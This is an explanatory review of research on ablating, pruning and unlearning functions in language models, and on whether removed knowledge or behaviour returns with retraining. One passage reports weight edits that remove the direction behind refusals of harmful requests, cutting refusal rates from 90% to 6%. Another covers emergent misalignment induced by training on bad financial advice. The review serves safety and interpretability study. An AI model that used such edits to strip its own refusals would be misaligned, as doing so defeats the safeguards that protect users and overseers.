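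The unrelated scores should include a measure of general language ability. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) tried to remove the Mary-and-John skill from Llama-3.2-1B by adding noise to ten components chosen with a standard method. Accuracy on the skill fell by 18 points, but average accuracy on 24 other tasks fell from 50% to 5%. *Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 11 to 210.

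Their own method lowered the skill's score by 43 points and left the other scores almost unchanged. But it trains a small weight edit with an objective that penalises changes on general text, so it is retrained removal. Its selectivity shows that such an edit exists, but doesn't show that the model had stored the skill separately.

The third control is to repeat the ablation with several replacement values, as Parodi and colleagues did. If zeros cause a collapse but means and resampled outputs do not, the collapse is probably off-distribution damage. If all three cause a collapse, off-distribution damage is a less likely explanation, though some spoofing could remain.

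Some ablations are selective. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed as few as five attention heads in models from the Llama and Qwen families. This lowered scores on the targeted skill by up to 60% and left scores on unrelated tasks largely intact. They identified the mathematics heads using a sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and zeroing those heads also greatly lowered scores on a separate arithmetic test. Removing some other heads damaged many skills at once. In preliminary tests, models that kept the selective heads but lost most of the others performed poorly, so much of the computation a skill needs happens outside its selective heads.

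### What a collapse shows about a capability

A collapse that passes these controls is good evidence that the trained network relies on the part for that task more than for others, but it does not show that the part stores the capability. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes an extreme case in which setting a few individual weights to zero in OLMo-1B, a small language model, multiplied its perplexity by 3,663. The model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell to 27%, close to guessing, even though those few weights are unlikely to have contained its knowledge of science.

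The same edit to the larger OLMo-7B raised perplexity from about 10 to 42,024, but the model still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Much of the knowledge had evidently survived, even though the model could hardly predict ordinary text. An evaluator who asked the model to write out its answers could easily have missed that knowledge.

As evidence of removal, a collapse therefore shows only that the behaviour does not appear while the part is disabled. If the model can no longer produce coherent text, nearly all its other behaviours will be missing too. A selective collapse is more informative, but it still doesn't show how much training would restore the capability. In Lo and colleagues' experiment with DistilBERT, very little training was enough.

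## What comes back when an ablated network is trained further

Right after an ablation, a network can compensate only with mechanisms it already has. If training resumes, the optimiser can build new ones. Whether it does depends largely on the training data, because the optimiser responds to errors in the network's output and has no information about which part is missing.

### How an error rebuilds a lost function

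Consider a network with one input $x$ and two weights whose contributions add up:

$$\text{output} = w_1 x + w_2 x$$

Its task is to copy the input, so the weights should sum to 1. Suppose training has left them at 0.9 and 0.1. An experimenter clamps the first weight to 0 and resumes training. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 changes each weight that is free to move by

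$$\Delta w = -0.5\,(\text{output} - \text{target})\,x.$$

With an input of 1, the output is 0.1 and the target is 1, so the first step raises the second weight from 0.1 to 0.55. That halves the error, and two more steps take the weight to 0.775 and then 0.8875. The second weight grows because it is the only free weight that can reduce the error.

If the data never use the feature, $x$ is always 0, so the change is also 0 and the second weight stays at 0.1 however long training lasts. The function remains lost, but one later training step on data that use it would halve the error.

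Training can also suppress the function. Suppose the experimenter restores both weights, freezes them, and adds a third weight that starts at 0. Training this weight towards an output of 0 moves it to −0.5, then −0.75, then −0.875. The output falls from 1 to 0.125, but the original weights are unchanged, so deleting the third weight fully restores the function. Many unlearning objectives resemble this case.

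| Case | Weight in training | Input and target | Its value at the start and after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Second, with the first clamped to 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.1, 0.55, 0.775, 0.8875 |
| Silence | Second, with the first clamped to 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Prohibition | Third, with the others frozen at 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 0, −0.5, −0.75, −0.875 |

Further training can restore a lost function only if some remaining path in the network can supply it. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) describes a recurrent network with an added module modelled on the cerebellum. The researchers disabled the module and retrained only the output layer. Accuracy mostly stayed close to chance on a parity task and recovered only partly on a second task. The output layer still received an error signal, but it could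 not make up for information that no longer reached it. Retraining the whole network might have produced a different result.

The way an experimenter disables a path can also prevent it from learning. Suppose a path has two weights in series, $a$ and $b$, so that it contributes $bax$. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$. If both are 0, neither changes, even though neither is frozen. If only one is 0, that weight can grow back.

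### Recovery after pruning

The best-known experiment of this kind is the one in which Lo and colleagues zeroed DistilBERT's place-name neurons and retrained it. They did the same to DistilGPT2, a small model that generates text, and also ran a control in which they zeroed a random half of its neurons. The F1 scores, averaged over three runs, were:

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons zeroed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons zeroed | DistilGPT2, random neurons zeroed |
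|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Just after zeroing | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

In one run, DistilBERT's score on place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after ablation, then rose to 0.941 after two epochs (passes through the training data) of further training. Zeroing the neurons that responded most to names of people gave a similar result.

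The training data still contained place names, so this is a case of demand. The damaged DistilBERT had also trained for two more epochs by the first measurement, a substantial amount given that the models originally learned the task in three. Only a comparison with a model never taught the task could show whether it relearned unusually fast.

The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did far more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, so the neurons ranked highest were not the ones that mattered most for the task. Lo and colleagues see the faster recovery after targeted pruning as a sign that networks reorganise in a directed way when they lose neurons for a concept. A simpler explanation is that those models had lost less. The final score of 0.507 is well above the starting score, but the models had eight more epochs of training by then. Giving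 an intact model the same extra training would show how much of the gain came from recovery.

A more recent experiment used larger models and found less complete recovery. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, worked with Qwen models specialised for mathematics or programming. They deleted the MLP neurons that were least specific to the model's speciality, then trained for two epochs with *LoRA*, a method that keeps the existing weights fixed and trains small added matrices. After they had deleted 35% of these neurons, the scores were:

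| Model | Intact | Pruned | Pruned and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Programming, 7 billion | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Programming, 1.5 billion | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

The models regained 43% to 59% of what they had lost. Siam and colleagues suspect that their narrow training data, about 7,000 examples per speciality, limited the recovery. Part of what returned was an ability more basic than mathematics, that of ending an answer. After pruning, the larger mathematics model repeated itself endlessly in almost every answer, often after it had already solved the problem. Fine-tuning reduced this to 18% of answers.

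When the researchers instead deleted the 10% of neurons most specific to the speciality, accuracy collapsed completely, while performance on unrelated tasks held up fairly well. They do not report retraining these models. Their recovery results therefore apply only to deleting neurons that mattered less, and it is unclear whether the same training would have rebuilt the speciality after the more targeted deletion.

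### How little demand is enough

The retraining data in these experiments covered only the task the network had lost. A developer who releases an edited model is more likely to worry about ordinary fine-tuning, in which the lost behaviour hardly appears. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, using five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They edited the weights to remove the direction that leads the models to refuse harmful requests, completely in three models and partially in two. This lowered the average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 6%.

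They then trained the models for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a general collection of example answers. They estimate that only about 0.1% of these answers are refusals, yet the refusal rate rose to 61%, and on average the edit lost 69% of its effect. The same training hardly changed the average refusal rate of unedited models, which went from 90% to 94%. But the unedited SOLAR's rate rose from 60% to 79%, so some of the apparent recovery in the edited SOLAR may have been new learning.

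A second kind of training, reinforcement learning, left the edit almost fully effective, with refusals at 7%. In this method, a separate model scores the trained model's answers. Harmful prompts were about as rare as in the first dataset, and complying with them earned low scores, which put some pressure on the models to refuse. But reinforcement learning can reward only answers that a model gives, and these models almost never refused. That may explain the difference between the two methods, though Glass and colleagues warn against comparing them directly because the datasets and settings also differed.

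They made a second edit to test whether recovery depends on demand from the training data. This edit strengthened a direction associated with short answers and cut the average length of brief answers from 108 tokens to 61. OpenOrca contains few examples that directly oppose brevity, and after training on it the average was still only 69. Recovery varied by model, however. Two models became even briefer and one did not change, while Qwen3-14B recovered most of its former length and SOLAR recovered all of it. Perhaps worked explanations encourage long answers even when no example explicitly demands them. Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of refusals in the data, which would be the most direct way to measure how recovery depends on demand.

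### Where the function returns

In the toy network, the clamp on the first weight forces the function to move. If the experimenter sets that weight to 0 but lets it train, both weights receive the same gradient. One step takes them to 0.45 and 0.55, which fully restores the function, with almost half of it at the original site. Where the function ends up therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter keeps the ablated part off during training.

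*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) describes a case in which nothing was ablated. The researchers studied the name movers of GPT-2 Small again, this time fine-tuning the model on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". The model had favoured the correct name by 3.55 points. After five epochs it favoured the wrong one by 11.06, and the name movers now promoted the repeated name. When the researchers retrained the model on correct sentences, the same heads copied the correct name again, more strongly than before. Repairing these heads was apparently the quickest way to reduce the error, because they already had most of the necessary mechanism.

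Training can also strengthen a backup head without any corruption or ablation. After three epochs on correct sentences, one backup head behaved like a name mover, and its direct contribution to the correct name rose from 0.4 to 1.8. However, heads that lower the correct name's score also grew stronger, so training does not strengthen only the components that seem to help.

In Lo and colleagues' DistilBERT, the response to place names partly reappeared in earlier layers. The final layer's share of the neurons that responded strongly to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers below rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2 the response spread fairly evenly over the layers. Neurons that began responding to place names tended to have responded to something similar before. One had responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, the words it responded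 to most included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight, "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were back among them. This looks like the second weight in the toy network, a weak path that grows, though Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is loose.

These layer figures come from ranking neurons against others in the same network. Some neurons always rank highest, so the ranking can suggest where a concept is concentrated, but not how strongly the network represents it or whether the top neurons produce the behaviour.

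Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, located a new route by intervening in the network. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice. Such narrow training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, which is called *emergent misalignment*. They had identified 20 features in layer 20 of 32 that could induce emergent misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During training, they penalised any movement of these features in the harmful direction.

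After one epoch, the strongest penalty had cut misaligned answers on unrelated prompts from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were now incoherent. The misalignment gradually returned with more epochs. Under a weaker penalty, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs.

Two tests narrowed down where the new route to misalignment lay. First, the researchers froze every layer after the twentieth and repeated the training. Misalignment still returned, so the later layers did not have to change. Second, in a model that had become misaligned again, they replaced the layer-20 activations at each generated token with those of the original model. This eliminated the misaligned answers without making any incoherent, so the decisive change was in layer 20 or earlier.

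The replacement covered everything in the residual stream at that point, so it could not identify which features were responsible. A new search found other features in layer 20 that could steer the behaviour, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. The experiment aimed to prevent a behaviour from developing rather than to remove an existing one, but it extends the idea of demand. Training on data that contained only bad financial advice brought back misbehaviour on other subjects, so a function can return because it shares machinery with something else needed to fit the data.

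### Ablating the old site again

A retrained model can be tested by ablating the original site again, which is the counterpart of giving a knockdown reagent to mutants. The function has moved if the ablation now does little damage, and it still depends on the original site if the ablation does as much damage as it did at first.

In the toy network, ablating the first weight originally removes 90% of the output. After retraining with that weight free to change, the same ablation removes 45%, so half of the weight's former contribution has moved elsewhere. If the experimenter instead holds the weight at 0 throughout retraining, ablating it again changes nothing, and the recovery itself shows that the network no longer depends on it. In real networks, self-repair can hide a remaining dependence and an unsuitable replacement value can exaggerate one, so the repeated ablation needs the same checks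 as any other.

Glass and colleagues did not run this control, but they did check whether training had reversed their edit. In the models that regained refusals, the weights recovered only about 1% of their original strength along the refusal direction. Across all their runs, training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited directions as along random ones, but what it added barely resembled what the edit had removed (cosine similarity 0.071, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one).

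They conclude that refusals returned through other pathways and predict that removing the direction again would no longer stop them. This is likely but not certain, because the measurements cover the weights, not how active the direction is when the model receives a harmful prompt. A small new pattern in the weights could still matter if it responded strongly to such prompts. Projecting the direction out again while running the retrained model would test the prediction.

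Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, did ablate an old site in altered models. They looked for the parameters that matter for programming in three chat models. For each parameter $\theta$, they multiplied its value by the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on code, because

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(0) \approx \theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}$$

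gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the parameter were 0. They took the top 0.5% of parameters by the size of this estimate and left out any that were also in the top 0.5% for general text. As a control, they zeroed an equally large set of other parameters, with similar magnitudes and in the same parts of the network. They tested programming on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, and mathematics on GSM8K.

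| Model | Test | Intact | Coding region zeroed | Control set zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 62.8 | 0.0 | 59.8 |
| | GSM8K | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral-7B | HumanEval | 38.4 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| | GSM8K | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 48.8 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| | GSM8K | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 |

The control makes it unlikely that programming collapsed simply because the model lost that many parameters of that size. But the region isn't specific to programming. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating it cut mathematics performance by more than three-quarters and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 8.3 to 15.3, compared with 9.4 for the control.

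Kum and colleagues then zeroed the same parameters in 21 altered versions of the models. Some had been *quantised* (their weights were stored less precisely), others had lost 30% of their weights to pruning, and others had been fine-tuned with LoRA. In almost all of them, zeroing these parameters brought the HumanEval score to 0 or close to it, while zeroing control parameters left it at 61% to 115% of its previous level.

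When the researchers searched for the coding region again in each altered model, the new region contained between 22% and 73% of the old one. Sampling noise cannot explain much of the difference, because repeating the search in an unaltered model recovered at least 92.7% of the region on average. The highest-ranked parameters had changed considerably, but the old set was still an effective target. In 20 of the 21 models, zeroing only the parameters common to both regions did more damage than zeroing the remaining parameters of either region, although it eliminated programming completely in only four models.

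This weakens any argument that uses a new search pointing to different components as evidence that a function has moved, including the argument from Lo and colleagues' layer figures. Their experiment did zero the old neurons, so something else must have contributed to the recovery, but the new ranking alone doesn't identify it. Ablating the neurons that now rank highest would be a better test.

The persistence of the coding region does not show that a network would fail to compensate for losing it, because Kum and colleagues never retrained a model after ablating the region. Quantisation and pruning involved no further training. Each LoRA model and the corresponding model in which the researchers had found the region were trained separately from the same checkpoint, rather than from each other. Both were trained on 500 general instructions, one with LoRA and the other with all its weights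 free. The coding region worked throughout, so training had no lost programming ability to restore. In the toy network, this corresponds to leaving the weights at 0.9 and 0.1. Their sum is already 1 and the error is 0, so training does not increase the second weight.

To test recovery, the researchers would have to zero the region, train the damaged model on code until its score returned, and then zero the region again. They would need to let the zeroed parameters update during training, because zeroing them again would have no effect if they had stayed at zero.

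## What fine-tuning for removal leaves in the network

Training a damaged network on code rewards any change that restores its ability to program. Unlearning by fine-tuning penalizes the network when the forgotten answer reappears, so it probably leaves a mechanism that blocks the answer rather than one that replaces a lost part.

### Three unlearning objectives

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $F$ and $R$ be the forget set and the retain set. *Gradient difference* is one of the baseline methods in *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark of questions about invented authors. It minimises

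$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term makes the right answers in the forget set less likely, while the second is ordinary training on the retain set. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the optimiser can always reduce the first term further. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that using the first term alone, called *gradient ascent*, soon ruins a model's general abilities and leaves it writing gibberish.

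They proposed *negative preference optimisation* (NPO) to slow this collapse. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before the unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\Big[\log\big(1 + r^\beta\big)\Big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For each example, the resulting gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

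$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

At the start $r = 1$, so $W = 1$ and the two methods' updates are equally strong. As the answer becomes less likely than it was at the start, $W$ falls towards 0 and NPO's updates weaken. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon that happens. Researchers usually add a retain term to NPO too.

*Representation misdirection* (RMU) acts on activations instead of outputs, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains in contrasting it with NPO. The developer chooses a layer, a random direction $u$ of length 1 and a size $c$. If $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at that layer for token $t$, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, the objective, as *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) writes it, is

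$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term moves the activations on forget-set text towards one arbitrary vector, and the second keeps the activations on other text as they were. Later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless input for any forget-set prompt.

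The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been taught the knowledge, but none of these formulas includes such a model. Gradient difference and NPO make the forgotten answer as unlikely as they can, and RMU makes the activations at one layer uninformative. None of these methods measures whether the weights that store the knowledge have changed.

### A suppressor rather than a substitute

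When a cell loses HDAC1 and makes more HDAC2, the extra HDAC2 makes up for the missing HDAC1. An unlearning loss penalises such a substitute, because a new route to the forgotten answer raises the loss just as the old one did. It rewards anything that blocks the answer, including an inhibitory part like the third weight in the toy network. The retain term also makes the old weights more likely to survive if retained facts depend on them, because changing them would then raise the loss. Gradient descent can also weaken the old route, so only measurement can show how much it removes and how much it covers up.

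Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppressors in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had made forget facts about celebrities. They multiplied each neuron's activation $h$ by the slope of the right answer's probability $P$:

$$A = h\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

A neuron with a positive $A$ supports the answer and one with a negative $A$ opposes it. Removal should shrink the positive influences, while suppression should enlarge the negative ones. With most of the methods tested, negative influence grew by more than positive influence shrank. After training with gradient difference, positive influence had fallen only in the last layers, and the added negative influence was mainly in the parts of attention heads that determine which earlier tokens each head draws on.

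Some of this growth may come from how influence is measured. The slope of a probability is roughly proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.09 when $P$ is 0.9 and 0.21 when $P$ is 0.3. If unlearning lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, positive and negative influences both more than double even if the neurons behave as before. That would exaggerate the new negative influence and hide some of the lost positive influence.

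Another of their results doesn't depend on that slope. The *logit lens* applies the network's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Yang and colleagues used it to compare the scores of the right answer and a random wrong one. In a model with no knowledge of the material, the right answer should score higher half the time, but after gradient difference it did so only about 20% of the time between layers 18 and 27. The right answer can't score lower that consistently unless the activations carry information about which answer is right, or the model has simply learned to avoid every word that served as an answer in the forget set. When the researchers penalised the growth of negative influence during unlearning, the figure returned to about 50%, and less of the forgotten material came back in later training.

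In very small networks, researchers can read the stored knowledge from the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise when any of several groups of inputs was fully switched on. The first-layer weights show which inputs belong to which group. The researchers used gradient ascent until the network no longer recognised one group, then compared that group's weights with the originals. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern and 1 an unrelated one, the difference was 0.000 for the neurons that detect groups and 0.002 for those that prevent false alarms. When they instead trained a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on the other groups only, the difference was about 1. This measure ignores the size of the weights, so it would miss a uniform weakening.

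Larger models show something similar. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studied gradient difference and a related method in two 7-billion-parameter models. It put original activations or weights back into the unlearned models to see which restored the knowledge. An MLP's output is a sum of stored vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. According to Lee, Kim and Jo's summary in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), unlearning had changed the coefficients in the final layers but not the stored vectors.

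### Checking the tests on models of known state

A positive result from an internal test is weak evidence of leftover knowledge if the test would also come out positive on a model that never had any. Kaleem therefore ran the usual tests on reference models whose internal state he knew because of how he made them. The models learned the birthplaces of 108 invented people, and he added 48 controls who appeared in no model's training data. Every birthplace came from a list of 12 cities.

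He made three kinds of reference model from each of two networks, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B:

- The *present* model learned all 108 birthplaces and answered every question about the people to forget correctly.
- The never-taught model, trained without the 48 people to forget, gave the right city for them 2% to 6% of the time.
- The suppressed model was a present model after NPO with its lower layers frozen. In some versions only the last layer could change, and in others roughly the top quarter of the layers.

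Making a model forget more also tends to damage it more generally, so Kaleem compared models at a matched point. For each run, he took the earliest checkpoint that gave at most 15% of the answers it was meant to forget, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the retained people, and raised perplexity on ordinary sentences by no more than 20%. The suppressed models reached this point easily, so a developer who watched only these three numbers would have no reason to look for a deeper removal.

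Each test gives one score per person, and Kaleem summarised the comparison with the never-taught model as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, this is the fraction of all possible pairs, with one score from each model, in which the model under test has the higher score, counting ties as half. If three people score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in the model under test and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the never-taught model, the tested model's score is higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and values near 0 and 1 mean clear separation in opposite directions.

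Behaviour failed this check because the suppressed models scored 0.51 to 0.58, about as close to 0.5 as never-taught models trained from other random seeds. Probes, the logit lens and relearning all passed, with values from 0.65 to 1.00. The logit lens gave identical results in the suppressed and present models below the point where Kaleem froze the network, and the answer disappeared only in the layers above.

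He also tested a simpler rule, that an unlearning method has worked if it moves the activations for forgotten people at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. The rule wrongly rejected a mathematical procedure that removes all linear information about the city from GPT-2's activations, and wrongly accepted a suppressed Qwen3 model in which 27 of 28 layers were unchanged. Lee and colleagues found that a standard measure of similarity between two models' activations also performed poorly, distinguishing models trained with the forget set from models trained without it at an AUROC of only 0.65.

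### Where probes and relearning disagree

Having checked the tests, Kaleem applied them to ordinary NPO and RMU. These are the AUROC values for Qwen3, except that the relearning range for the suppressed models also covers GPT-2:

| Test | Suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
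| Gain on other forgotten people after relearning half | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Like RMU, NPO produced a conflict between probe and relearning results, though a weaker one. Kaleem concludes that both methods removed the part of the information that a linear probe can read and left whatever makes relearning fast. He suggests that the weights may still be close to the values that stored the facts.

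There is a more specific explanation for RMU. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes how the method collapses the activations for the forget set to a single point, and a probe can't tell Paris from Oslo if both prompts produce the same vector. In Kaleem's Qwen3 run, RMU steered layer 21 and trained only the MLPs of layers 18 to 20. Everything below them was still identical to the model that knew the birthplaces, so a probe there would have given the same result as in the present model. The RMU model was therefore a kind of suppressed model itself, but the probes were applied at and above the layer where RMU had scrambled the facts.

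This explanation doesn't apply to NPO, which could change every layer, but the evidence that NPO left something behind is also weaker. Its relearning scores on Qwen3, 0.58 to 0.61, are not far above the scores that Kaleem treats as showing no separation in the behavioural test. He also compared relearning with only one never-taught model, so there is no estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. The GPT-2 results give some support to the idea that something remained. The two usable NPO runs had values of 0.69 and 0.61, and their gains were 34% to 68% of the suppressed models' gains.

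The experiment is limited by its tiny models and one-word facts, and several comparisons rest on few runs. NPO reached the matched point on Qwen3 in all three runs only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on perplexity. RMU only just reached it on Qwen3 and never reached it on GPT-2. Gradient difference failed on both models because it damaged general text prediction too much before the model had forgotten enough, so the experiment doesn't show what the method leaves behind at an acceptable level of damage.

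### Pushing the answer below the never-taught level

One test that requires no access to the weights or activations flagged every unlearned model. Kaleem measured the log-probability of the correct city in *nats*, where a drop of 1 nat makes an answer about 2.7 times less likely. The never-taught GPT-2 gave the correct city an average of −9 nats, or about one chance in 8,000. The two NPO models gave it −33 and −36 nats, less than one chance in 100 trillion. On Qwen3, the NPO models scored 23 to 46 nats below the never-taught model, and RMU scored 8 below. All these models, and the suppressed ones, had an AUROC between 0.10 and 0.17.

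This is *over-suppression*. We wouldn't expect a model that was never trained on text about a person to make that person's birthplace so improbable. Part of the drop is general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability of the right answer for the controls by 10 to 17 nats. But for the forgotten people it fell a further 8 to 10 nats on GPT-2 and 13 to 32 on Qwen3. For RMU, nearly all of the drop was specific to the forgotten people.

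NPO's formula helps explain why it overshoots. Kaleem set $\beta$ to 0.1, and the present model gave the right answer a probability close to 1. When the answer's log-probability has fallen by 9 nats, to the never-taught level on GPT-2, $r^\beta$ is $e^{-0.9} = 0.41$ and the weight $W$ is 0.58, so NPO still pushes 58% as hard as gradient ascent would. At −33 nats, the weight is still about 0.07.

Over-suppression shows that a model treats the forgotten people differently from strangers, but it is weaker evidence that the model still stores their birthplaces. The suppressed GPT-2 models and the RMU model chose the right city in about 15% of cases, more often than a never-taught model, so they can't have ranked it last for everyone. They may partly have learned to avoid naming any city for these people, which would reveal who is on the forget list but not where they were born.

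Other experiments show that unlearning methods can leave a model above or below the never-taught level. *FaLW* (2026) reports that an unlearning method called SalUn consistently gives forgotten examples lower probabilities than a retrained model does. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), NPO stopped short of the never-taught level on TOFU. After unlearning 10% of the authors, a small Llama model gave the informative words in the forgotten answers a probability of 0.57, compared with 0.96 before unlearning and 0.42 for a model retrained without those authors. Gradient ascent ended above the retrained model on that task and below it when the forget set was smaller. Since the objective has no term for the never-taught level, a model's final probabilities depend on when the developer stops training.

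### Restoring the earlier distribution

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, argue that unlearning should aim directly for the never-taught level. They taught invented facts to nine models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using five random seeds each, and produced 820 unlearned versions. Like Kaleem, they found that gradient ascent and NPO made the forgotten answers far less likely than they are in a never-taught model.

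One of their alternatives keeps a copy of the model from before it learned the facts, $\pi_0$, as well as the copy that knows them, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $D_F$ and $D_R$ measure how far apart two models' predictions are on the forget set and the retain set, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_F(\pi_\theta, \pi_0) + w\,D_R(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$D_F$ has a minimum, unlike the first term of gradient difference. Once the forgotten answers are as likely as they were before the model learned them, making them less likely raises the loss. Reverting to the earlier copy of the model would also undo the retained facts it learned at the same time. The method still requires that copy, which a developer may not have if the unwanted material was spread throughout pretraining.

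At equal levels of forgetting, this objective and another restoring method left models about half as far from the never-taught model as gradient ascent and NPO did. But Yang and Yeung measured that distance on wordings used in training, and they show that this measure can be misleading. Among the versions that were adequate by this measure, the average loss on forgotten facts in new wordings was 2.82 nats lower than the never-taught level, which means the right answer was about 17 times more likely than in the never-taught model.

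This figure has the opposite sign from the gap Kaleem found, though he cites it as the same gap. His models made the answer too unlikely, while the models behind this figure made it too likely, so knowledge remained. The two findings are compatible, because training can make an answer much less likely in the wordings it covers and hardly affect it in others. Kaleem's models did not show this pattern when he reworded the questions, perhaps because he trained them on six sentence patterns for each person. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* found a similar gap in a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Of the forgotten questions that the unlearned models got wrong, they answered 25% correctly whenever the options were reordered, compared with 6% for the retrained model.

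Yang and Yeung then used a stricter standard, which included new wordings and allowed for differences among never-taught models. Only 38 of the 820 versions met it. The restoring objective had no successes when it could change every weight. When it could only switch off selected MLP weights, 16 of 100 versions passed, compared with about 4% for NPO and gradient ascent. Which weights may change therefore seems to matter at least as much as the target. However, 29 of the 38 successes came from the Qwen models, where the standard was loosest because never-taught models differed most from one another.

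They also built a pure suppressor by subtracting 10 from the score of each answer meant to be forgotten, in models that still knew the facts. In 12 of 45 cases, this happened to put the answers close enough to the never-taught level to pass every test that only runs the model. A check for over-suppression can therefore expose careless unlearning, but a developer could deliberately pass it by choosing a suitable penalty.

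### Copying activations between models

Probes and the logit lens both have to read the information in a fixed way. Lee and colleagues instead used a network that already knows the facts to do the reading. They ran it on a question, replaced its residual stream at one layer with that of another model, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. They did this once with a never-taught model as the donor and once with the unlearned model. The fraction erased at that layer is

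$$\text{erased} = \frac{\text{drop with the unlearned donor}}{\text{drop with the never-taught donor}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. They averaged it over the layers where the never-taught donor made a difference, giving more weight to those where it mattered most.

In one example, the never-taught donor lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.838 nats at layer 11, while the unlearned donor lowered it by only 0.088. By this measure, unlearning had removed about 10% of the knowledge at that layer, but the logit lens indicated complete removal. Unlearning had apparently changed the activations into a form that the knowing model's later layers could still use but the output step could not decode. This may also explain why probes and the lens sometimes indicate more complete removal than relearning does.

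Lee and colleagues tested the score on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best. They used model outputs to pick each method's best setting from 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. At those settings, gradient difference (0.52), NPO (0.62) and RMU (0.67) all scored below the threshold, while a method that trains the model to give plausible alternative answers reached 0.82. In one model that had learned to reply "I don't know", the average was 0.08.

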